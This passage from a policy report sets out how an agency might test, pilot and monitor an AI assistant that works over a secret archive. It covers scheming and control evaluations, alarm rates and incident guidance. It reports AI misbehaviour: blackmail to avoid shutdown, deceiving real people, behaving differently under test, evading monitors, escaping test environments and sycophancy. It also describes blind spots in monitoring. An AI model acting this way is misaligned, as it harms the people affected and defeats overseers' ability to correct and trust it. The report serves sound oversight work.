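- gain access to a restricted tool in secret
- lie about facts, its actions or its abilities.

For the hypothetical agency, the items about restricted tools, secret reporting and lying matter most, because its assistant is deployed alongside an archive of secret material and writes reports that others act on.

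Apollo also proposes control evaluations, which test whether the safeguards would contain a misaligned model that the other tests had failed to detect. Both kinds of test would start in controlled conditions during development. Agencies would then repeat them in operational testing, starting with unclassified, low-stakes work and gradually moving to more sensitive tasks. If the model showed any worrying behaviour, it would go back to the earlier stage. Agencies would set acceptable failure rates in the test plan beforehand, and until official guidance existed, they could write those rates into contracts for prototypes.

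The stages are sensible, and the control evaluations are the best part of the proposal. The failure rates are harder to defend, because a rate predicts future behaviour only if the model treats each test like any other task, and a scheming model by definition might not. Apollo concedes that finding no scheming does not prove there is none, which is why it also wants the control evaluations.

### Whether security settings make misalignment likelier

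CNAS argues that misalignment may be more likely in national security work than elsewhere, for three reasons. First, conflict produces situations unlike anything in training, partly because adversaries try to create them. Second, the training data contains a lot of fiction about military AI turning on its operators, and there is some evidence that such stories influence models. Third, developers usually train models to be helpful, honest and harmless, while security work requires them to withhold information, support deception and help with the use of force, but only when authorised.

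The third reason applies most directly to the invented agency. Its assistant has to disclose Thursday's shipment to one reader and hide it from another, and a model generally inclined towards openness could get that wrong. The argument from fiction is the most speculative. CNAS says there has been only limited research on whether military settings change how often models misbehave, so for now its claim is a reason to test.

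### The objection that the scenarios are contrived

Much of the evidence for misalignment comes from situations that researchers invented. In Anthropic's best-known experiment, from June 2025, models with access to a fictional company's email learned that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut them down. Leading models often resorted to blackmail. Critics called the set-up unrealistic, and the researchers agreed that so many cues would rarely occur together in real use. CNAS accepts that misbehaviour has so far been worse in experiments than in deployment, but argues that a failure in a contrived scenario still limits what a developer can promise about less contrived ones.

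That reply shows that a model can fail, not how often it does. The objection therefore applies most strongly to Apollo's acceptable failure rates. If testers write 100 tempting scenarios and the model fails 4, the 4 per cent rate depends partly on which scenarios the testers thought of. Repeating the tests on near-real data, as Apollo proposes, reduces this problem but does not remove it. More experiments of the same kind do not answer the objection either. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) adds four kinds of failure, including sabotaged code and help with fraud, but these are also case studies that researchers constructed.

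The Mythos 5 incident is stronger evidence, because nobody designed the test to tempt the model into deceiving anyone and the people it deceived were real. The conditions were still unusual, because the filters were off, the model had open internet access and the task was sometimes impossible. Severe cases also appear to be rare. Anthropic used Claude to review 9.2 million transcripts that showed signs of internet access and found no other incidents as serious as the four it already knew about.

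A deployer should ask how closely its own use resembles those conditions. A shop's chatbot resembles them only slightly. A military cyber unit might well want a model with fewer refusals, broad access and permission to keep trying, which is close to the setup in UK AISI's test. The CNAS argument is more convincing for that unit than for the invented agency, whose assistant can search and draft but cannot send anything without approval.

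### Testing without access to the internals

An agency that buys a closed model cannot suppress the model's awareness of being tested or read its internal activity. It can ask the developer for the results of experiments that do, especially how much worse the model behaved when that awareness was suppressed. The agency can also do a good deal of testing itself.

The simplest experiment is to run the same tasks in two versions, one with obvious signs of a test, such as a made-up country or a folder called "evaluation", and one with real names and ordinary clutter. Suppose the assistant opens a restricted file it does not need in 20 of 2,000 obvious tests and in 44 of 2,000 disguised ones. If the tasks were independent, a gap that large would arise by chance only about once in 400 experiments. The agency should then rely on the disguised results and assume that real use could be worse. If the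 two rates match, the agency has learned only that these particular signs made no difference. Unneeded file openings are a better measure here than leaks, which are too rare to compare.

Testers can also ask the assistant afterwards what it thought the task was for. When Järviniemi and colleagues did this, Mythos 5 said the task was a test of alignment 45 per cent of the time, although it had raised the possibility in only 2 per cent of runs. Asking may prompt the suspicion, so the answers are more useful for comparing two sets of tasks than for measuring awareness.

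When the assistant does misbehave, changing one detail at a time can help explain why. *Why Did My Model Do That?* applies this method to a model that reported a company's wrongdoing. With the same content, the model sent its report in 88 per cent of cases when the recipient was the company's board, 23 per cent when it was a regulator and 11 per cent when it was a landlord. This suggested that the model was responding to the recipient's financial stake in the company rather than acting on a general wish to expose the truth. The model's own explanations helped little because it endorsed many motives at once. The agency could vary the reader's rank, the deadline or the classification of a file in the same way.

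Some test tasks should have no permitted solution. For example, an analyst might ask for a summary of a report that neither the analyst nor the assistant may open, but that the assistant could reach through a colleague's unlocked session. The assistant should say that the task cannot be done. The invented agency should run several hundred such cases on its sealed copy and count any use of the colleague's session as a failure, even if the assistant reasons that the situation is obviously a test.

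Finally, the agency can find out what a misaligned model could do without waiting for misalignment to appear. CNAS recommends exercises in which a red team gets the same access as the model and looks for ways to cause harm that the safeguards would miss. The red-team plan already puts a script in the model's place, but a skilled person is a harder test because they can behave well for a week and choose when to act. If that person can get a secret report to an uncleared reader, the agency should reduce the assistant's permissions before release, however well the model has behaved.

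## Limited rollout and monitoring

Even when a skilled person plays the part of a misaligned model, the test takes place on a sealed copy, with requests that testers chose. To find out whether the assistant behaves the same way in real use, the hypothetical agency has to give it real work, starting with a few users and limited permissions.

### What real use adds

In 2025 NIST held three workshops on monitoring AI after release, with over 250 participants, and reviewed 87 papers. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026; NIST AI 800-4) reports the results. According to the report, most testing before release takes place in controlled settings, which cannot reproduce the variety of real use.

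The agency's testers drew their cases from requests made last quarter, when analysts had no assistant. Once analysts have one, they will ask for things nobody asked the old search tool for. They will learn which phrasings get a quick answer, and some will stop opening the sources. Workshop participants wanted to know how to record these changes. They also worried about staff who have an approved tool but still put some questions to AI services on personal accounts, where the employer cannot monitor them.

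A limited rollout with no observed attacks is weak evidence that a system is secure, because attackers may wait for the wider rollout. For example, a foreign intelligence service that can manipulate the system with a planted document has little reason to use that document on a trial of 50 people if it expects 20,000 people to get access later.

Many organisations release AI without a plan for learning from its use. Konrad and colleagues cite a review of documents for AI medical devices approved by the US Food and Drug Administration. Only 9 per cent of the documents contained a forward-looking study of the device after release.

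### Four stages

The agency writes down the conditions for each stage before the first one begins. All the figures in the table are invented.

| Stage | What the agency measures | What allows the next stage | What sends the assistant back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow mode: 6,000 copied requests a day for eight weeks | Leaks that would have happened, invented or missing facts, breakdowns | At most 10 confirmed leaks in 240,000 tasks | An eleventh leak |
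| Pilot: 50 analysts for eight weeks | Errors in finished reports, planted errors that analysts catch, overrides, complaints | Reports no worse than those of 50 similar analysts without the assistant; every shutdown drill finished in 15 minutes | 12 confirmed leaks in 60,000 tasks, or analysts missing more than one planted error in five |
| Wider groups: 500 analysts, then 5,000, for four weeks each | The same, plus leaks in partner drafts, alarms per day and the share of tasks inside the approved use | No leak in 30,000 partner drafts; officers review every alarm within a day | Any leak in a partner draft, more than 1 leak in 10,000 tasks overall, or a growing backlog of alarms |
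| Full release: 20,000 analysts | The same, plus a fixed set of test tasks every week | Approval lapses after a year unless the agency renews it | 80 confirmed leaks in a day, or a change nobody approved |

At any stage, exposing a human source to an uncleared reader halts the rollout.

In **shadow mode**, the agency runs the assistant on real requests without letting its outputs take effect. Analysts keep using their old tools, and only the testers see the assistant's drafts. A leak in a draft reaches nobody without clearance, so the agency can run many tasks without endangering a source. Its 240,000 tasks would support the limit of 1 in 10,000 even with ten confirmed leaks, after a reasonable allowance for leaks the checks miss and for similar requests from the same analyst. Shadow mode also tests the assistant on this week's revoked clearances and badly scanned cables. But because analysts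 don't read the drafts, the agency cannot learn whether they would catch an error or what they would ask next.

The pilot shows how analysts and the assistant work together, though it is too small to confirm the leak limit. The agency restricts the assistant to actions it can reverse, such as saving a draft that someone can delete. A leak is harder to undo because the reader has already seen the text. The agency can therefore choose 50 analysts who are cleared for everything in the pilot archive and set the assistant to treat each of them as having a lower clearance. If a restricted paragraph then appears in a draft, the agency records a leak, but no uncleared person has read it. If officers catch nine leaks in ten, an assistant leaking exactly at the limit would produce 12 or more confirmed leaks in only about one pilot in 100.

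The agency should choose teams for the wider groups at random, so that the teams still waiting can serve as a fair comparison. Drafts for foreign partners begin at this stage, and an officer approves each one. If these drafts are 1 per cent of the work, 5,000 analysts produce 1,500 a day, or 30,000 in 20 working days. At five minutes each, reading a day's drafts takes about 16 officers. After full release it would take more than 60, so the agency has to decide by then whether to pay for them or rely on the rule that keeps restricted files out of partner drafts.

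Deployers also need to be able to reverse a full release. Konrad and colleagues propose that every deployment have written triggers for restricting or withdrawing it, a named person who decides, and a record of how long action takes after a trigger. They would refuse authorisation if any required part were missing, however good the test scores. They also propose measuring the share of real requests that fall inside the approved use. If 15 per cent of the agency's requests were for staff appraisals, which nobody had tested, the evidence would cover only the other 85 per cent.

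### Six kinds of monitoring

Rao and colleagues sort monitoring into six kinds. For each kind, the table lists a measure for the invented agency and difficulties reported by practitioners or in the literature.

| Kind | What it checks | The agency's measure | Reported difficulties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functionality | The system still works as intended | Leaks; relevant reports that a search missed | Few reliable answers to compare with; no settled thresholds; gradual decline is hard to detect |
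| Operational | Service stays consistent | Archives that fail to respond | Logs scattered across many machines |
| Human factors | People can understand the system and get good work from it | Planted errors that analysts catch | Little research on how users and systems change each other |
| Security | The system resists attack and misuse | Hidden instructions in retrieved documents | A model may behave differently when monitored |
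| Compliance | The system follows laws and policies | Files opened above the reader's clearance | Rules are complex and keep changing |
| Large-scale impacts | Wider effects on people | The same mistake in many teams' reports | No settled measures; incident records miss harm spread thinly over many people |

Some problems affect all six. Participants complained of a lack of standards, high costs and a shortage of qualified staff. Several did not know what to measure, and one did not know what the plan was after a monitor found something odd. Others mentioned the streetlight effect, the habit of looking where data is easy to get. The agency could do this by watching delays and error messages, which computers count automatically, more closely than paraphrased secrets, which people have to find.

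NIST AI 800-4 surveys difficulties raised by participants or found in papers. It does not measure how common each one is or recommend how to solve it. A deployer can use the six kinds of monitoring as a checklist for its own plan, but has to choose the measures and thresholds itself.

### What to log

Monitoring depends on records that let an investigator reconstruct a failure. The invented agency should keep:

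- **Inputs:** the request, the reader's clearance at that moment and every passage the search tool gave the model
- **Outputs:** each version of a draft, including those the analyst threw away
- **Tool actions:** every search, file opened and permission refused, with the version of each component
- **Written reasoning:** whatever the developer makes available
- **Overrides:** corrections by analysts, blocked drafts that an officer released, and sessions that someone stopped
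- **Complaints:** reports from analysts and from the people who receive their work, including partner agencies.

Overrides are usually more informative than surveys. A workshop participant told NIST that people tend to ignore pop-up questionnaires or answer them only when unhappy. But an override rate can mislead. If analysts corrected 10 per cent of drafts in March and 2 per cent in June, the assistant may have improved, or the analysts may have stopped reading carefully. Checking how many of the planted errors they caught helps to distinguish between these explanations.

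Qi and colleagues recommend tamper-evident logs with version numbers and as little personal data as possible. The assistant should not be able to edit the logs. The logs also need strong protection, because a record of 600,000 tasks a day would soon hold much of the archive's most sensitive material in one place. The agency can reduce this danger by storing each document's identifier and cryptographic fingerprint instead of its text, if the archive keeps old versions.

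### The arithmetic of alarms

Nobody can read 600,000 results a day, so the agency needs an automatic monitor to flag suspicious ones. Suppose the assistant leaks exactly at the limit, and the monitor catches 90 per cent of leaks and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of harmless results.

- Real alarms: 60 × 0.90 = 54
- False alarms: 599,940 × 0.001 ≈ 600
- Total: about 654 a day, of which 1 in 12 is real

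The monitor also misses six leaks. Reviewing its alarms, at five minutes each, takes about 55 hours a day, or seven officers. Investigating the 54 real leaks it catches each day, at two days per leak, would occupy another 108 officers, so the agency has to hire for both jobs and needs far more people for investigation than for review.

The reviewers' workload depends mostly on the false-alarm rate. The grading model used in the agency's earlier tests wrongly flagged 1 per cent of clean drafts, which was tolerable for 30,000 tasks. In full use it would raise about 6,050 alarms a day, and checking them would take 63 reviewers, so the agency cannot simply move it into live use.

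When the assistant leaks less often, each alarm is less likely to be real. If the leak rate fell to 1 in 60,000, there would be 9 real alarms a day among about 609, or 1 in 68. Reviewers who dismiss 67 harmless drafts for every leak will probably start to dismiss leaks too. The agency can check for this by adding known leaks to the queue and counting how many the reviewers confirm.

A second automatic check can reduce the number of false alarms. Suppose it keeps 95 per cent of the real alarms and dismisses 90 per cent of the false ones. The officers then receive about 111 alarms a day, nearly half of them real, and three more leaks get through. This works only if the second check makes different mistakes from the first, so the two should not run on the same model.

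### When to block automatically

To prevent a leak, the agency has to run the monitor on a draft before an analyst reads it and hold back whatever the monitor flags. A monitor that examines the draft afterwards can only record the leak.

At a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent, automatic blocking would hold back 600 good results a day. An average analyst would be affected only about once every 33 working days, but some of the 600 will be urgent, such as a warning of an attack that night, and should not wait behind routine results. The monitor should therefore hold a draft instead of deleting it, and a duty officer should be able to release it within minutes, with the decision on record.

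Blocking commands is riskier in critical infrastructure. If a monitor at a waterworks wrongly blocks a command to close a valve, the block may cause a flood. The operator needs a safe default for each kind of command, which may be to let the command through and alert a person.

For the assistant as a whole, the agency needs a trigger that responds to a real change without shutting down the service whenever the count is high by chance. If the assistant is exactly at the limit, officers can expect to confirm about 54 leaks a day. With a trigger of 80 confirmed leaks in a day, chance alone would cause a shutdown only about once in five years, assuming leaks are independent. If the leak rate doubled, the count would reach 80 on the first day with a probability of over 99 per cent. Smaller rises are easier to detect in weekly totals. With a trigger of 440 confirmed leaks in seven days, the agency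 would have about a 75 per cent chance of detecting a one-fifth rise in any given week. Real leaks often share a cause, such as one mishandled report, so false shutdowns would be more frequent than calculated here.

The response need not be a full shutdown. Japan's AI Safety Institute warns that organisations unable to see how far an AI incident extends may suspend far more than necessary. If the agency can see from its logs that every leak came from one archive, it can disconnect that archive and leave the other five running.

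### How OpenAI monitors its own agents

OpenAI has published figures from a monitor on the coding agents its staff use. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that the company monitored tens of millions of trajectories, the step-by-step records of what an agent did, over five months. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts, many because staff were deliberately trying to make the agents misbehave. None of the real conversations triggered the highest-severity alert, which OpenAI reserves for rare cases such as coherent scheming.

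If "tens of millions" means at least 20 million, there was at most one such alert per 20,000 trajectories. At the same rate, the invented agency would get no more than 30 alerts a day, which a small team could handle. But OpenAI was looking for misaligned behaviour in coding, and a monitor for leaked secrets might raise many more alerts.

A monitor's miss rate is the hardest figure to obtain. OpenAI compared its monitor's alerts with cases employees had reported separately, and found that the monitor had flagged all of those cases and others. This check is useful, and the agency could repeat it with its analysts' complaints. However, it cannot detect failures that neither the monitor nor the employees noticed, which are the ones a deceptive model would try to produce. OpenAI's monitor also reviewed actions after they happened, so it could not prevent them.

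By October 2026 OpenAI had a layered monitoring system. *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the layers in order: probes that read a model's internal activity, a reviewing model, an investigating agent, a further automated investigation and finally people. OpenAI tests these layers on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, audits current traffic and runs red-team exercises against the monitoring. A deployer using a closed model usually cannot install the probes, but it can copy the other layers and the tests.

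OpenAI needed better monitoring. In September, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands of incidents, from both internal tests and real use, in which models had misbehaved, for example by bypassing safeguards or trying to avoid monitors. The count included failed attempts, some of the tests were meant to provoke misbehaviour, and most incidents had caused no known harm. Mills's sources pointed out that the companies run hundreds of thousands of tests or more, so even a low rate of misbehaviour produces a large total.

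### The October 2026 guidance on incidents

In 2026, the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA (the civilian cybersecurity agency) issued *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, voluntary guidance that sets out ten practices in five stages. It followed incidents that summer in which several companies' models escaped from test environments and hacked real organisations. The guidance refers to AI as "super intelligence", the government's new term.

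- **Prepare:** put technical controls in place, and get staff ready to respond.
- **Detect:** monitor for unexpected activity, and check and protect the monitors themselves.
- **Respond:** collect and keep evidence, and shut down the activity.
- **Recover:** verify and strengthen containment before the agent resumes work.
- **Report:** coordinate with those affected, notify the government and share information publicly.

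NIST, NSA and CISA give detailed advice on preparation that fits the invented agency well. They recommend giving an agent only the access its task needs, deciding in advance how to respond to defined scenarios, and automating the enforcement. They advise organisations to expect agents to often find and exploit mistakes in the security settings. They also recommend drills, severity scores and a channel for outsiders to report problems. At the agency, a partner official could use that channel to report that a draft contained something it should not have.

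They define a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that break the operator's limits, and a near-miss as an event that could foreseeably have led to one. If the assistant used a colleague's unlocked session to open a forbidden file, that would be a control incident. But the definition excludes actions that follow from a prompt injection or a deliberate backdoor, because an adversary instructed them. The leak the agency fears most, in which a foreign service plants a document to cause it, would therefore count as an ordinary cybersecurity incident. Investigators seldom know the cause on the first day, so the agency should record all leaks in one place and classify them later.

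*Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the three agencies also want senior executives to take part in decisions to pause or restart a project, and caution against relying only on AI to monitor AI. However, Chris Painter, president of the testing organisation METR, told Congress in October that leading companies rely almost entirely on AI monitors because there is too much data for people to read. The deploying agency faces the same constraint, so its officers should keep reading a small random sample of what the monitor passed, as they did in testing.

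The guidance is mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, though the three agencies say it may also apply to deployers. NSA (2026) went further in its announcement, urging every organisation that uses such AI to adopt the practices and calling them particularly crucial for people who protect national security systems. A military cyber unit that deploys autonomous agents is closer to the guidance's main audience than the invented agency is.

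### When the developer cannot see the failures

A developer can study its commercial customers' traffic to learn how its model fails. It sees none of the traffic on a classified network, so the people who understand the model best do not know what went wrong there. The agency's officers can see each failure but may not be able to tell whether it came from a weakness in the model or a fault in the search tool.

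A NIST workshop participant asked "How to conduct monitoring in an air-gapped, secure environment?", where machines have no outside connection. Rao and colleagues list this as a difficulty but offer no procedure. They also cite a warning that many federal agencies lack critical capacity to oversee algorithms. A participant added that organisations with too few experts risk blind spots and overconfidence.

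Some help is available for the shortage of skills. In-Q-Tel (2026), which invests in technology for US intelligence agencies, believes few organisations are prepared for AI failures. It has written a guidebook for responding to them and runs tabletop exercises, in which staff talk through an invented crisis. In one, a data scientist discovers bias in a tool for detecting faked videos after officials have used it on a video with grave geopolitical consequences. In-Q-Tel is working with partners across the US government to spread these practices. These exercises teach deployers how to respond to a failure but give the developer no information about it.

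There is still no agreement on who should share what information with whom. NIST held a workshop on AI incidents in May 2026 with more than 400 participants. In November, NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) listed the division of responsibility among developers, deployers and users as future work, along with monitoring and evidence collection.

Meanwhile, the hypothetical agency can require the developer, by contract, to supply a few engineers with security clearances to examine failures on site. It can also reproduce a failure using fictional documents. Suppose the assistant reveals Thursday's shipment in a draft for a partner. A tester writes a report about a fictional cargo with the same layout and markings, makes the same request, and checks whether the assistant leaks that information too. If it does, the developer can study the copy at its own offices once a security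 officer has approved it for release. Failures that appear only with the real documents have to stay inside the agency, so the on-site engineers should examine those first.

### What an update does to the evidence

The agency's contract should forbid changes the agency has not approved, but the agency will want some updates, and each one makes part of the earlier evidence out of date. Even a routine update can go wrong. Konrad and colleagues mention a GPT-4o update that had already reached the public when OpenAI withdrew it in April 2025 because the model had become sycophantic, telling users what they wanted to hear.

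Which tests to repeat depends on what changed:

- **The language model:** the 30,000 ordinary tasks, the 300 attack campaigns, the disguised tests and the trials with analysts. The agency also has to measure again how many leaks its monitor catches, because a new model may paraphrase secrets differently.
- **Instructions or filter settings:** the ordinary tasks, the attack campaigns and the permitted requests, since a stricter instruction may make the assistant refuse legitimate work.
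- **The search tool or clearance list:** every combination of marking and clearance, the cases with changed clearances and the script that obeys every planted instruction, followed by a sample of ordinary tasks.
- **A new archive:** tasks and attacks that use its documents.
- **A new group of users:** a sample of their requests, followed by a new calculation of the overall leak rate for the changed mix of tasks.

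The new version then goes through the four stages again, usually faster. In shadow mode, it can answer copies of live requests while the old version serves the analysts. Testers can compare the two versions' drafts for the same request, focusing on pairs that draw on different documents. The old version should stay ready for immediate use until the new one has completed every stage.

Behaviour can also change when nobody has updated anything, because the archive grows and analysts bring different work. If errors on the fixed test tasks increase, some component has probably changed. If errors increase only in live work, the more likely cause is a change in the requests or the documents. The agency should count serious mistakes and, as in the disguised tests, unneeded file openings instead of leaks.

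Deployers may not be able to retest every new model in full. The red-team plan alone takes 60 working days, or 12 weeks, while Anthropic replaced Fable 5.1 after about ten weeks. The Pentagon's 30-day deadline for adopting frontier models leaves even less time. An agency under that deadline could use the new model for unclassified work within the 30 days and keep the old one on the restricted archive until the tests are complete. Otherwise the agency would have to connect the archive to the new model before it had finished measuring how well that model resists attack.

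## Which institutions can produce the evidence

The invented agency could not carry out its whole test plan alone. If two security officers each spend five minutes on every one of 30,000 partner drafts, the reviews take 5,000 hours in total, or about two and a half years full-time for one person. The red team needs six cleared specialists for 30 of its 60 working days, and the experiments on the model's internal activity require someone with access to its weights. Every outside institution that might help lacks something.

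Five conditions determine what an institution can contribute:

- **Access to the model.** Anyone with an account can send prompts, but searching for a backdoor or suppressing awareness of a test usually takes the weights.
- **Security clearance.** Testers without one cannot open the archive, so they have to work with fictional documents.
- **Knowledge of the work.** Someone has to notice that a draft has left out the one report that mattered.
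- **Independence.** A tester should not lose money, promotion or future access by reporting a bad result.
- **Capacity.** Thirty thousand tasks take people, computers and time.

Besides the developer and the agency's own testers, several institutions in government could produce the evidence. CAISI and UK AISI test advanced models. The NSA collects foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks. The Energy Department's laboratories include Los Alamos and Livermore, which design America's nuclear weapons. Federally funded research and development centres (FFRDCs) are mostly non-profit organisations that work for a government sponsor under long-term agreements. Most of the energy laboratories are legally FFRDCs too, but their nuclear work distinguishes them from the others. Military test offices test whether equipment works when troops use it. Outside government,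 METR and Apollo Research test models mainly for dangerous abilities and deception.

| Institution | Access to the model | Clearance | Knowledge of the work | Independence | Capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Complete | Some staff | Little | None; it sells the model | Large |
| Deployer's own testers | The whole system, but seldom a closed model's weights | Full | The best | Partial; their employer wants the system | Usually small |
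| CAISI | Early, by voluntary agreement | Leads unclassified tests | Little | From developers, but not from the White House | More than 40 evaluations by May 2026 |
| UK AISI and its counterparts | Early for some models, by voluntary agreement | At most their own governments' secrets | Little | From developers, though they rely on them for access | Strong in the UK, uneven elsewhere |
| NSA | Up to 30 days' early access, if developers volunteer | Full | Strong on intelligence and attackers | From developers, but it applies a standard it helped to set | Skilled; size not public |
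| Energy laboratories | By agreement | Full, including nuclear secrets | Strong on weapons science | From developers, except where they are partners | Very large computers |
| Other FFRDCs | Through their sponsor | Full | Good | From developers, but not from their sponsor | Existing staff and secure sites |
| Military test offices | Through the programme under test | Full | Strong on weapons and troops | From the programme, but not fully from the Pentagon | The Pentagon's central office lost about half its staff in 2025 |
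| METR and Apollo | By agreement with the developer | Limited | Little | Separate firms, but they need developers' permission | Small expert teams |

### Who can answer which question

The agency's own testers should judge whether the assistant can do the work, because only experienced analysts know what a good report looks like. An FFRDC could design the trial and provide reviewers who have no stake in the purchase. For a weapon or a targeting system, a military test office would do this job.

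The failure rate depends on the agency's mix of tasks, its clearance list and its archive, so no outside result can replace the agency's own count. Cleared FFRDC staff could still help by grading drafts alongside the security officers, and an FFRDC statistician could set the number of tasks before anyone has seen a result.

Outsiders are better placed to find out whether an adversary can make the assistant fail, because engineers who built a system tend to overlook the routes they forgot to close. CAISI and UK AISI have shown in their work on agent hijacking that new attacks can be much more effective than old ones. They could develop attacks on an unclassified copy of the assistant with fictional documents. Specialists from the NSA or an FFRDC could then try those attacks on the sealed copy, along with methods they know foreign services use.

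No single institution has both kinds of access needed to compare a model's behaviour in use with its behaviour in tests. The agency has the logs of real work, while the developer has the weights, which it can share with UK AISI or Apollo for experiments on the model's internals. The agency can ask for those experiments on the exact version it has bought, then search its logs for the kinds of misbehaviour they reveal.

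Because the agency relies on its own testers, their independence matters. The head of testing should report to someone other than the manager who promised the release date, and should be able to send a bad result to the agency's inspector general without asking permission.

### CAISI and NIST's new test programme

Both of the US government's specialist AI centres have new names because of a September presidential order to replace the term "AI", according to Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*. The NSA's AI Security Center is now the Super Intelligence Security Center, the name used in the agency's October release on incident guidance (NSA, 2026). CAISI is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), although its web page still uses the old abbreviation in some headings. A contract that refers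 to either centre should give both its old and new names.

NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes a center with a limited role in testing AI. The center makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations, focusing on demonstrable risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. It also examines foreign systems for backdoors and other hidden behaviour. Its most useful task for the report's hypothetical agency is developing test methods with the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies, because it can do this without using classified files.

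CAISI's access has grown. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported in May that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had signed agreements for testing their models. The agreements let evaluators test a model before and after its release, according to Executive Gov (2026). By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Developers often provided versions with reduced safeguards or none. As with the system cards, the agency cannot apply a rate measured on those versions to an assistant with its safeguards on.

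Deployers may never see CAISI's results. In June, Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relayed a Wall Street Journal report that officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to stop publishing its reports. Senator Budd urged Cairncross and the president's science adviser to let CAISI publish as much as possible, arguing that its research helps developers of models and benchmarks (Senator Budd's office, 2026).

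CAISI still published some results. NIST's website lists later news items on GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, two open-weight models from the Chinese company Z.ai. A deployer worried about a Chinese model inside a contractor's product can therefore still find official results, but may not find any when choosing between two American models.

NIST also started a separate programme, the AI Technology Evaluation, in July 2026. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reports that it will grade models on data that only NIST holds. The first phase covers quantum science, genomics and public safety, according to *NIST Launches New Testbed Program to Evaluate AI Model Performance* (Bennet, 2026). An emergency service might find the public safety results useful. A good score would give the invented agency a reason to shortlist a model, but genomics questions are very different from half-translated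 intercepts.

### UK AISI and the other institutes

UK AISI can provide more evidence on misalignment. Its replays of the Mythos 5 incident examined why a model misbehaved in more depth than most customers could, and it published the details, including its own mistakes. The institutes of Singapore and South Korea have tested agents at ordinary office work, which is closer to what most deployers need than tests of weapons knowledge. An American agency can use their published methods without telling them anything about its own archive.

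None of these institutes can test the invented agency's real system unless the US government shares secrets with them. Close allies exchange intelligence, but being allowed to read a report does not entitle them to examine a whole archive and the filters that protect it. UK AISI also depends on developers for early access to their models, and most of the leading developers are American. Because the US government's new framework is secret, it is unclear whether it limits what these developers can share with foreign governments.

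### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed the order behind that framework on 2 June 2026, three days before Memorandum 11. Section 3, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets up a process with four steps:

1. The Treasury, the NSA and CISA, working with other officials, build a classified set of benchmarks for advanced cyber capabilities, and agencies choose a threshold.
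2. A developer may ask whether a model it is building meets the threshold. The NSA's director decides, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA, among others. A model that meets the threshold is a "covered frontier model".
3. The developer may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before the date on which it plans to release the model to other "trusted partners".
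4. The developer and the government choose those partners together. They get the model early, partly so that they can strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure.

The order makes participation voluntary and states that it does not authorise any licensing requirement. According to Gizmodo, an earlier draft had a 90-day window. A 30-day window contains about 21 working days, roughly a third of the 60 that the hypothetical agency plans to spend red-teaming a single system.

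The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the order does not define a covered model, relies on existing budgets and leaves unclear which organisation should do the technical work. Coverage could have gaps if a major developer declines to take part, officials draw the criteria too narrowly or the review is too short to find the risks. The service also points out that federal systems holding sensitive details of many models would attract attackers.

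A more immediate difficulty for deployers is that the order does not mention them. It tells agencies to share their assessments with AI developers and researchers "as appropriate". The invented agency, as part of the government, could ask the NSA directly, but a water company would have to ask the developer, which might not be allowed to answer.

### The unpublished framework

The administration finished the detailed rules for this process at the start of August. The White House official who confirmed this gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026). Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that the White House did not plan to release the text and that only participating companies would learn the details. In September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026)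 reported that officials had still not released it.

More than two dozen organisations from the left and the right signed a letter asking for the framework's release, Semafor reported. Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026) describes the non-profit's Freedom of Information Act lawsuit of 1 September, which seeks the framework's contents, the names of the participating companies and the legal basis for the arrangement. The two sides reached an agreement that month, but the administration later declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

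Basic questions about the framework were still open in mid-October. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI*, asks which models the framework covers, who has access to the framework itself and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The list of participants is not public either. DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*, reported in August that the NSA's deputy director did not say which companies were taking part.

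Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reported that the framework leaves out open models. A deployer that builds its system on downloaded weights will get no evidence from this process, whichever country the model comes from.

The NSA has good reasons to keep its test questions secret. If it published them, developers could train models to pass them, and foreign services could see which attacks the agency worries about. These reasons do not explain why the rules for becoming a trusted partner, or the names of the participating companies, have to stay secret. With the rules secret, a hospital that wants early access to a model for its cyber defence cannot tell whether it would qualify.

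Critics also doubt that the process is voluntary. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), also by Conner, cites two events within weeks of the order. On 12 June the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which removed them from public access. Two weeks later OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and launched it broadly only after the administration agreed. The centre, a liberal think tank, accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, but objects to a president having this power without public rules or court review.

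Whoever is right about the politics, deployers should plan for the possibility that they could suddenly lose a model for reasons unrelated to their own tests. The export controls arrived three days after Fable 5 went on sale. Deployers may also mistake official permission to release a model for an official finding that it works, which the order does not provide for.

### Why a cyber benchmark does not measure reliability

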